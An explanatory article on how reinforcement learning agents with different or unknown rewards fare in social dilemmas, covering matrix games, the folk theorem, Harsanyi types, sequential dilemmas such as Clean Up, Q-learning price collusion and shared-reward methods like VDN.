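# Cooperation among reinforcement learning agents with different and unknown interests

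## Games, learners and private rewards

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs (agents) learn by trial and error in one environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. If all the agents receive the same reward, their problem is coordination. If each has its own, they face a further problem, because what earns one agent more may leave the others with less. When every agent follows its own reward, the group can end up with less than it could have had, which is called a social dilemma. Overfishing and deforestation are familiar cases. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) adds Internet congestion and the behaviour of pricing algorithms.

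Most methods for getting learning agents to cooperate in social dilemmas assume either that the agents share a reward or that each agent can see what the others are rewarded for. Often neither is true of agents that belong to different owners. How such agents might cooperate is a question for both machine learning and game theory, which has studied conflicts of interest since the 1940s.

### Learning from reward

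In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Many current methods represent the policy as a neural network with adjustable parameters θ and improve it by policy gradient. The agent acts for a while, and the algorithm then shifts θ slightly so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. The direction of the shift is the average of Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s), where π is the policy and Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Only the agent's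 own rewards enter this formula, through Q.

A Markov game extends the single-agent model to several agents. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state once all the agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent, which may depend on every agent's actions. In the partially observable version, each agent receives only its own observation of the state, such as the few squares of a grid around it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) reports that research on mixed motives mostly uses this version. The review also sorts Markov games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a fully cooperative game, all the reward functions are identical. In a competitive (zero-sum) game, one agent's gain is another's loss. Games in between are called mixed-motive games,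 and in these the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

### The prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken

The smallest mixed-motive games have two players, one state and one time step. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. By convention R (reward) is the payoff to each when both cooperate, and P (punishment) the payoff to each when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The prisoner's dilemma is any such game with T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 it looks like this, the row player's payoff first:

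| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so a player that cares only about its own payoff doesn't need to predict what the other will do. The co-player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

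*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures two separate reasons to defect. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator (here 2). Fear is P − S, the loss avoided by not cooperating with a defector (here 1). Changing the payoffs can remove one motive and leave the other. If T falls from 5 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, where only fear remains. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by deserting a partner who is after the stag, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. In Chicken, the motive is greed, and a player defects in the hope that the other will give way. Two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves (cooperates) loses face, but a crash is worse for both than swerving alone.

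| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Stable outcomes without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates and the other defects |

Fatima and colleagues trace a strict definition of a social dilemma to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who required that defection be the better choice whatever the others do. Of the three games, only the prisoner's dilemma meets this definition. Most later work uses a looser one that includes all three. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) states a version of it as inequalities: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The third inequality means that mutual cooperation gives players more than taking turns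 exploiting each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player gets 5 from two rounds of turn-taking and 6 from two rounds of mutual cooperation.

Real conflicts are rarely this symmetrical. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore gives each agent its own payoffs R, T, P and S and requires the conditions to hold for both agents, so one may face a large temptation to defect and the other a small one. It also extends the conditions to sequential social dilemmas, which are Markov games where cooperating and defecting are whole policies rather than single moves.

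### Equilibrium and repeated play

A best response is a policy that earns a player as much as possible, given the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which every player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. The last column of the table lists the equilibria in which players do not randomise, and *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) derives the same pattern for the three games. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium even though both players would earn more if they both cooperated.

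Stag Hunt and Chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Let p be the probability that the co-player cooperates. In the Stag Hunt above, cooperating brings 3p on average and defecting brings 1 + p, so cooperating is better only if the co-player is more likely than not to cooperate. In Chicken, cooperating brings 1 + 2p and defecting brings 4p, so cooperating is better only if p is below one half. When p is one half, a player does equally well either way, so it is an equilibrium in each game for both players to cooperate with probability one half. Each player then gets an average of 1.5 in the Stag Hunt and 2 in Chicken. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls Chicken only a weak dilemma, because players still cooperate some of the time in this equilibrium, though less than would be best.

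Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma because players can base their moves on what the other did before. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. With the payoffs above and a discount factor γ (which can also be read as the probability of another round), steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 3/(1 − γ). Steady defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which is less than steady cooperation earns when γ exceeds 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, gives payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This totals 5/(1 − γ²), which is more than steady cooperation earns when γ is below 2/3. Once γ is at least 2/3, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself, and two players who use it cooperate in every round.

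*The evolution of cooperation* (1981), the paper by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton that made tit-for-tat famous, combined an evolutionary model with a computer tournament between strategies. Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among uncooperative players, do well against many other strategies and resist invasion once established. Repeating a game can add cooperative equilibria, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because it is a best response to itself.

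The folk theorem describes how many equilibria repetition adds. It got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from a player's reservation value, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 1, because the best reply to constant defection is to defect. If the players can together produce a set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than their reservation value, and they discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. In the short proof, everyone follows the pattern of play that yields these payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player's payoff to its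 reservation value forever. Because the players discount the future so little, this loss outweighs any gain from departing.

This argument has a gap, because punishing may hurt the punishers, who might then prefer not to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin close the gap by making punishments temporary and threatening to punish anyone who doesn't carry them out. The theorem then holds in full for two players, but for three or more it also needs a condition on the payoffs that lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment.

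Mutual cooperation at (3, 3) is an equilibrium among patient players, but so is a pattern in which they cooperate in half the rounds and the first player exploits the second in the rest, giving the first an average of 4 a round and the second 1.5. The theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, which limits its use to someone who wants agents to cooperate. Fatima and colleagues note that classical theory also does not explain how players would come to expect the same equilibrium, or how play might move from one to another. These are the practical questions for learning agents.

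If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first. Players must also be able to tell who deviated. For games where players see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions, *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) adds the condition that deviations by different players affect the signal in statistically distinguishable ways. And to threaten to hold a co-player to its reservation value, a player needs some idea of what the co-player dislikes.

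### Different rewards, unknown rewards, unknown policies

Agents may have different rewards, may not know one another's rewards, and may not know one another's policies. Any of these three conditions can hold without the others, though people often conflate them.

Players' interests can conflict even when their rewards are known. In the matrix games above, each player can see the other's payoffs, yet both still defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Rewards can also be private in cooperative settings. Du and colleagues describe one in which each agent's reward function may be confidential, though all the agents work to raise the group's average reward. Agents that know they share an interest may still not know each other's policies. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision and know this, but they can still collide because neither knows which way the other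 will turn.

An agent that can read a co-player's code knows exactly how the co-player will act in every state, even if it doesn't know the co-player's reward. The code is enough to compute a best response if the co-player's policy is fixed. The reward matters when the co-player learns, because it determines how the policy will change, and when the two agents are trying to find an arrangement that suits them both.

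Textbook game theory assumes that all players know all payoffs, but a reinforcement learning agent usually starts with no knowledge of any reward function, including its own. It learns about its own by collecting rewards.

The economist John Harsanyi developed the formal account of unknown rewards. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, considered two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The first firm's choice depends on what it believes about the second firm's payoffs, what it thinks the second firm believes about the first's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by giving each player a type, which sums up its payoffs and beliefs. Chance draws all the types at the start from a probability distribution that every player knows, and each player then sees only its own type.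 This turns ignorance of the rules into ignorance of an earlier chance move, which game theorists could already analyze. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that every Nash equilibrium of the converted game gives an equilibrium of the original one.

Two players who would both gain from cooperating may defect because neither knows the other's payoffs. Suppose each player has the Stag Hunt payoffs from the table with probability q and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs otherwise, and knows only its own. A prisoner's dilemma player always defects, so a Stag Hunt player can expect cooperation with probability at most q. It does better by cooperating only if that probability exceeds one half. At q = 0.4, even if every other Stag Hunt player cooperated, it would earn 1.2 on average by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. Two Stag Hunt players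 who meet will therefore both defect, although mutual cooperation would have been an equilibrium if each had known the other's payoffs.

But uncertainty about interests can also help cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, a small chance that the co-player has unusual payoffs breaks the backward induction that leads to defection in every round, because a player may now cooperate to maintain a reputation. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a long enough game, an arbitrarily small chance of unusual payoffs can support a close approximation of any outcome that the infinitely repeated game allows. The outcome depends on which unusual payoffs the players suspect.

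Harsanyi's construction relies on a probability distribution that all players share. He defended this assumption at length and also treated the case where the players' beliefs are inconsistent with each other. It is not obvious where two learning systems from different developers would get a shared distribution. In much of the later work on types, an agent can still update its beliefs about a partner from the partner's actions, but the two no longer have to start from the same beliefs.

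### Measuring how well a group does

To call one outcome better than another for a group takes a welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes from the agents' returns. Three are common. The collective return is the sum of all the returns (the average gives the same ranking when the number of agents is fixed). A second rule looks only at the return of the worst-off agent. Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or in bargaining problems the product of what each agent gains over having no agreement; it makes sense only when the quantities are positive. Here are three outcomes for three agents:

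| Outcome | Returns | Collective return | Worst-off agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 6, 6, 4 | 16 | 4 | 144 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |

The sum is highest in A, although the third agent gets almost nothing there. C is best if outcomes are ranked by how much the worst-off agent gets. Nash welfare is highest in B, because a product falls steeply when any one factor is small but still rises when the others grow.

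Changing the units of reward also affects the measures differently. These units are arbitrary, since multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten leaves its best policy unchanged. If we do this to the third agent, the sums become 30, 52 and 60, so C now comes first and A last. The ranking by the worst-off agent also reverses, putting A first. The products all grow tenfold and keep their order. An experimenter who wrote every reward function can at least choose the units and calculate all three measures, but an agent that observes only its own rewards cannot calculate any of them.

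## How self-interested learners behave in social dilemmas

The simplest way to put learning agents into a social dilemma is to give each one a single-agent algorithm and its own reward. Such an agent, called an independent learner, maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It needs no information about the others' rewards, so it can run even when their interests are unknown. But single-agent algorithms assume that the environment stays the same, and here it keeps changing as the other agents learn. Du and colleagues note that independent learners perform worse as a result.

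In most of the dilemmas described below, independent learners end up defecting. The best-known exception is in simulated markets, where pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high.

### Policy gradient in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma often give each agent a memory of one round. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), for example, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Such policies include tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and defects from then on. These agents can play cooperative equilibria, but the same paper describes such equilibria as "notoriously hard to converge to" for self-interested learners.

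If two agents begin by cooperating half the time, whatever happened before, the first policy gradient updates make both less likely to cooperate after every outcome. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the co-player cooperates and 1 more if it defects, or 1.5 more on average. Defecting also doesn't reduce the agent's later rewards, because the co-player's next move doesn't depend on it.

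An agent benefits from cooperating only if its co-player already responds to cooperation. Let d be the probability that the co-player cooperates after the agent cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after the agent defects. The co-player's cooperation in the next round adds 3 to the agent's payoff if the agent cooperates in that round and 4 if it defects, or 3.5 on average if the agent still does each half the time. Cooperating now is worthwhile if γ × 3.5d exceeds 1.5, the average immediate loss from cooperating. When γ is close to 1, d has to be about 0.43. A co-player that cooperates 72% of the time after cooperation and 28% of the time after defection would be just responsive enough.

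Neither agent has a reason to reciprocate. If the co-player ignores what an agent does, rewarding the co-player's cooperation only lowers the agent's own return. Reciprocity could still raise that return by teaching the co-player to cooperate, but ordinary policy gradient doesn't account for this effect, because it calculates returns against the co-player's current policy. The agents also experience mutual cooperation less often as they defect more. When each cooperates in one round out of ten, both cooperate in only about one round in a hundred.

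An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) argues that constant defection often has a larger basin than policies that maintain cooperation. In its experiment, agents with one round of memory learned by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, under a range of payoffs. They reliably learned to cooperate only when cooperation was the better move whatever the co-player did, in which case the game is no longer a dilemma.

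In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), ordinary policy gradient stayed close to the lowest possible level of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round, policy gradient reached cooperation from only 27.0% of starting policies on an evenly spaced grid.

Larger groups may do better if their members learn at different speeds. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) considers a population of selfish agents that each improve their strategy by following the gradient of their payoff against the whole population. Differences in learning speed can determine whether the population settles on unconditional defection or on stable cooperation that is close to the best outcome for the group.

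### Gathering and Wolfpack

An agent in a matrix game cooperates by choosing a move, but in a fishery or an office it also has to learn how to cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a definition that covers such cases. It uses a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. When two of these policies play each other from a given starting state, their long-term payoffs take the place of R, T, S and P in a matrix game. The Markov game and the two sets form a sequential social dilemma if, for some starting state, these payoffs satisfy the inequalities given earlier.

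The researcher has to decide which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

For larger groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* replaces the four payoffs with a Schelling diagram, which plots an agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. The motive to defect is greed if defecting has the higher payoff when many others cooperate, and fear if it has the higher payoff when few do.

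Leibo and colleagues built two games to test how independent learners behave. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. A collected apple reappears after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns nothing directly, so the only benefit is having the apples to itself for a while. The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and training lasted 40 million steps.

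The researchers measured defection by how often agents fired. Agents fired often when apples were slow to reappear or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. The researchers then treated policies learned under peaceful conditions as cooperators and policies learned under harsh conditions as defectors, and matched them against each other. Most of the settings that met the definition of a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time. The "cooperators" are agents that learned where there was little reason to fight. They do not practise reciprocity, so the payoffs do not show how an agent that cooperates more selectively would fare.

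In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third. When one of them touches the prey, every hunter within a certain distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. The hunters made joint captures more often when the bonus for them was larger and when that distance was greater. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken.

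Changing the agents had less obvious effects. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone, so in each game a larger network helped agents with the harder behaviour. According to *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary by DeepMind, where the team worked, agents with larger networks attacked more often in Gathering at every level of scarcity. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games.

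Agents that discounted the future less defected more in both games. In Gathering, an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed, so a more patient agent has more reason to attack. Patience can sustain cooperation in repeated games, as the folk theorem shows, but only if agents expect defection to reduce their later rewards. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because neither could collect them fast enough to benefit from being alone.

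### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Later research has relied heavily on two games for larger groups, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In both, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat.

| | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent cooperates | It leaves the apples to clean a polluted river | It leaves apples unpicked |
| Who pays | The cleaner, who collects nothing meanwhile | The agent that holds back |
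| Who gains | Everyone who picks apples, including agents that never clean | Everyone who picks there later |
| How apples grow back | Faster when the river is cleaner, and not at all above a certain level of waste | Faster when there are more apples nearby, and never once an area is bare |

The versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* have five agents, each of which sees a 15 × 15 window of the map. In Clean Up, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the river. An episode begins with slightly too much waste for apples to grow, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans. In Commons Harvest, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.005 per step if one apple is within two squares, 0.02 if two are, and 0.05 if three or more are. The average waits are 200, 50 and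 20 steps in an episode of 1,000, so a patch stripped to its last apple recovers ten times more slowly than one left with three. Taking the last apple destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Agents in both games can also fine each other, which reduces the reward of the agent imposing the fine by 1 and its target's by 50.

The rules vary between versions, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses seven agents in both games, with four large and two small patches of apples in Commons Harvest. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also uses seven agents in Commons Harvest, on a 16 × 38 map.

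Independent learners do badly in both games. In Clean Up, an agent that cleans receives no reward for it. The apples appear later and elsewhere, and agents that stayed in the orchard get to them first. In Commons Harvest, eating an apple brings an immediate reward, while the damage comes later and falls on everyone. The 2018 inequity-aversion study used a policy-gradient algorithm called A3C as its selfish baseline, and this failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game. (The same study made agents averse to unequal rewards, which helped.)

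In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in a newer and much faster set of nine games, using the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. They trained agents either with individual rewards or with a common reward, which gave every agent the same signal. In Clean Up, agents with individual rewards had an average return of 0, against 970 with a common reward. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the figures were 67 and 420. Agents with individual rewards left about one apple on the map there, while those with a common reward left about 24. Individual rewards gave lower returns in all nine games, although the gap was smaller in some. In a mining game where agents can dig iron alone or gold together, for example, returns were 446 and 726. Because the algorithm was the same, the comparison suggests that the agents could learn the necessary skills but that their incentives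 held them back.

Agents fail to cooperate in the two games for different reasons. Guo and colleagues found that the motive to defect in Clean Up is greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean the river, but once enough agents are cleaning, another does better by staying in the orchard. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the motive is fear. An agent does better by cooperating if everyone else does, but a single defector can ruin the harvest by taking the last apple of each patch. Mutual restraint can therefore be in every agent's interest, yet independent learners still don't learn it, much as policy gradient usually fails to reach the cooperative equilibrium of Stag Hunt.

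The same problem appears in smaller games and with more capable agents. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used a game with two agents and one tree of 16 apples, and report that adding a collective component to individual incentives reduced the number of collapses. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) put language models into open-ended versions of both games. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept the river clean and earned high returns. GPT-6-Sol and several others cleaned less in later trials and earned less, and some agents explicitly decided after a successful trial to leave the cleaning to others. None of the models fully solved either dilemma. Language models start with a great deal of prior knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about learning from scratch, but it shows that agents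 more capable than those of 2017 are still tempted to free-ride.

### When Q-learners cooperate

Economists have found independent learners that cooperate in price competition, where cooperation is usually unwelcome. Firms that compete on price face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the others but all earn more if prices stay high. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an agreement.

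Many of these studies use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) reported an influential simulation of Q-learners. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, including Calvano, write that the simulation showed Q-learners can sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing each other, and they study when such behaviour will emerge.

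Bertrand and colleagues prove that two Q-learners can move from always defecting to a cooperative policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. The proof requires that the agents remember one round and share a single table of estimates, which must start with suitably optimistic values.

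An example shows why these conditions matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a game in which two players each have $2 and may put it into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g and split equally between the players. With g = 1.8, each player ends with $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor ends with $1.80 and the other player with $3.80. The example here uses γ = 0.6, as in the experiments by Bertrand and colleagues, and leaves out exploration for simplicity.

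1. Both agents defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value of 5. They have never tried cooperating there, so that estimate stays where it started, at 6 for example. Once the estimate for defecting drops below 6, both cooperate.
2. They now alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5, which is what alternating is worth at that point. If the untested estimate for cooperating there started at 8, it eventually becomes the higher of the two.
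3. Both agents then cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. This turns out to be worth 9, so the estimate rises and they have no reason to change again.

Because both agents use the same table, they try cooperation at the same time. An agent that tried it alone would receive 1.8, the lowest payoff in the game.

With exploration, the proven result holds with high probability if the learning rate α and exploration rate ε are small enough. In simulations, smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, and the agents never cooperated at ε = 0.2. After initial training against a random player, deep Q-networks also moved from defection to the Pavlov strategy.

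The temptation to defect must also be modest. Pavlov is stable only if γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), which is 0.125 in this example. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio is 1, which γ cannot exceed, so Pavlov is never stable. A player who defects against it gets 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, which is the same total with more of it received in the first round.

Grim trigger is the other cooperative policy that can be stable for these learners. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies a related learning rule and calculates that, for an intermediate range of discount factors, grim trigger's basin of attraction covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting configurations. Whether agents learn grim trigger therefore depends a good deal on their initial settings. Learning more gradually can enlarge the basin.

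### What separates the two results

Memory is part of the explanation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that agents whose policies ignore the past can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough for cooperation. It concludes that a reported cooperation rate reflects the algorithm, the memory and the discount factor all at once. But the policy-gradient agents of 2017 still defected, even though they could also remember one round. Q-learning does not guarantee cooperation either. The agents in Gathering were Q-learners, and they fought over scarce apples. Their policies depended only on what they could currently see, so they could not respond to a rival's earlier attacks.

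The starting point seems to matter more. An optimistic Q-learner keeps a high estimate for cooperation until it tries it, whereas a policy-gradient agent judges cooperation by how much it earns against the co-player's current behaviour. Sharing one table also protects Q-learners from being exploited when they first cooperate. Cooperation is less stable when two Q-learners have separate tables. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which such agents switch between strategies but play Pavlov most of the time. But sharing is not enough on its own. The agents in the main *SocialJax* training runs shared one network and still did poorly with individual rewards. Bertrand and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for future work, so it is unclear whether an optimistic start would help those too.

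Theory now covers more than the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which high prices persist among any number of Q-learning firms, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that deep reinforcement learning also reaches a collusive outcome in some runs. Whether any of this happens in real markets is disputed. The strongest field evidence that Bertrand and colleagues cite comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software raised margins only when competing stations also used it.

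*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), however, reports that collusion broke down when researchers moved trained policies from the training environment to the market, and that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no consensus on whether algorithmic collusion exists. Learning can also be very slow. In one comparison from *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), the slower of two agents reached the cooperative optimum, but the faster one, which never settled on a single equilibrium, had earned about 17% more after a million rounds.

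These Q-learners cooperate without ever observing each other's rewards, which shows that cooperation does not always require that knowledge. But the proof by Bertrand and colleagues covers only a symmetric game in which the two agents share a Q-table, so each in effect plays against an agent with the same interests and policy. The proof does not extend to agents with different interests.

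## The case for assuming shared or known interests

Most multi-agent methods avoid the trouble that independent learners have in social dilemmas by assuming that all the agents share one reward, that two agents have exactly opposed rewards, or that the training algorithm has access to every agent's reward. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a platform for testing agents in mixed-motive games, write that benchmarks have historically favoured fully cooperative or strictly competitive games. Both have a clean theory, in which a cooperative game reduces to finding the best joint policy and a competitive one to finding the best result that a player can guarantee itself.

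### Teams with one owner

A shared reward often describes the problem accurately. A company that owns a fleet of warehouse robots doesn't care which robot makes a delivery. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever et al., 2017) gives the examples of coordinating traffic signals and raising the output of a factory with many interacting parts. In such cases, the owner can give every agent the same reward function. Giving each agent its own reward instead might create an unnecessary social dilemma, as individual rewards did in the *SocialJax* comparison.

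A shared reward also makes it easier to measure success. All the agents have the same return, so the collective return, the worst-off agent's return and Nash welfare rank outcomes the same way as long as returns are positive. Researchers can therefore compare two algorithms on any one of these measures. The agents may still get stuck in a poor equilibrium, but they would all benefit from moving to a better one.

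Assuming that rewards are known is also practical, because most research takes place in simulation, where the experimenter writes all the reward functions and loses nothing by letting the algorithm use them.

### Opposed interests and self-play

Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself or against agents that learn alongside it. It works best when there is a clear standard for what the agent should end up doing, as there is in two-player zero-sum games. In the game below, each number is the amount the first player wins and the second player loses.

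| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: up** | 2 | −1 |
| **First player: down** | −1 | 1 |

If the first player chooses up 40% of the time, it wins 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average against left and −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 against right, so it wins 0.2 whatever the second player does. The second player can hold it to 0.2 by choosing left 40% of the time. The game's minimax value is therefore 0.2, which is the most the first player can guarantee itself and the least the second player can hold it to.

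*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) explains why two-player zero-sum games were a productive place to start. The minimax solution is also a Nash equilibrium, and linear programming finds it in polynomial time. Equilibrium policies are interchangeable, so two agents that each learned one in separate training runs are still in equilibrium when they play each other. A minimax policy also guarantees an agent at least the value of the game, even if the agent has misjudged how its opponent plays or what its opponent wants.

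Self-play doesn't always find these policies, because two learners can cycle through strategies like rock, paper and scissors, each switching to beat the other. But researchers can check how close an agent is to such a policy by training an opponent to beat it and measuring how far the agent's payoff falls below the minimax value.

In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, these advantages disappear. In Chicken, each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way. If two drivers have each learned through self-play that the other will swerve, they crash when they meet. Payoff guarantees aren't much use either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets its best guarantee by defecting, but when both defect, both do worse than if they had cooperated. And where several equilibria suit different players, researchers have no agreed measure of which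 one an algorithm should find.

### Combining individual values into a team value

Agents with a shared reward still have to work out which of them earned it. Sunehag and colleagues point out that an independent learner trained on a team reward may credit its own last action for a reward that a teammate earned out of sight. A single central learner that controls every agent avoids this, but it has to choose among all combinations of their actions, about 1.7 million for eight agents with six actions each. In one of their experiments, a central learner also produced a "lazy" agent, which did nothing while its partner worked. They compare this to a football team trained on goals scored, where the weaker player learns not to shoot because the team usually does worse when that player does.

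Their solution, value decomposition networks (VDN), trains the agents together but lets them act separately. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits it with starting the popularity of such methods in deep reinforcement learning. VDN assumes that the team's expected return is approximately a sum of individual values,

Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ),

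where hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Training repeats four steps:

1. Each agent's network takes in that agent's own observations and estimates a value for each of its actions.
2. The algorithm adds up the values of the actions that the agents took.
3. It compares this sum with a target, which is the team reward plus γ times the sum of each agent's highest value at the next step.
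4. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference.

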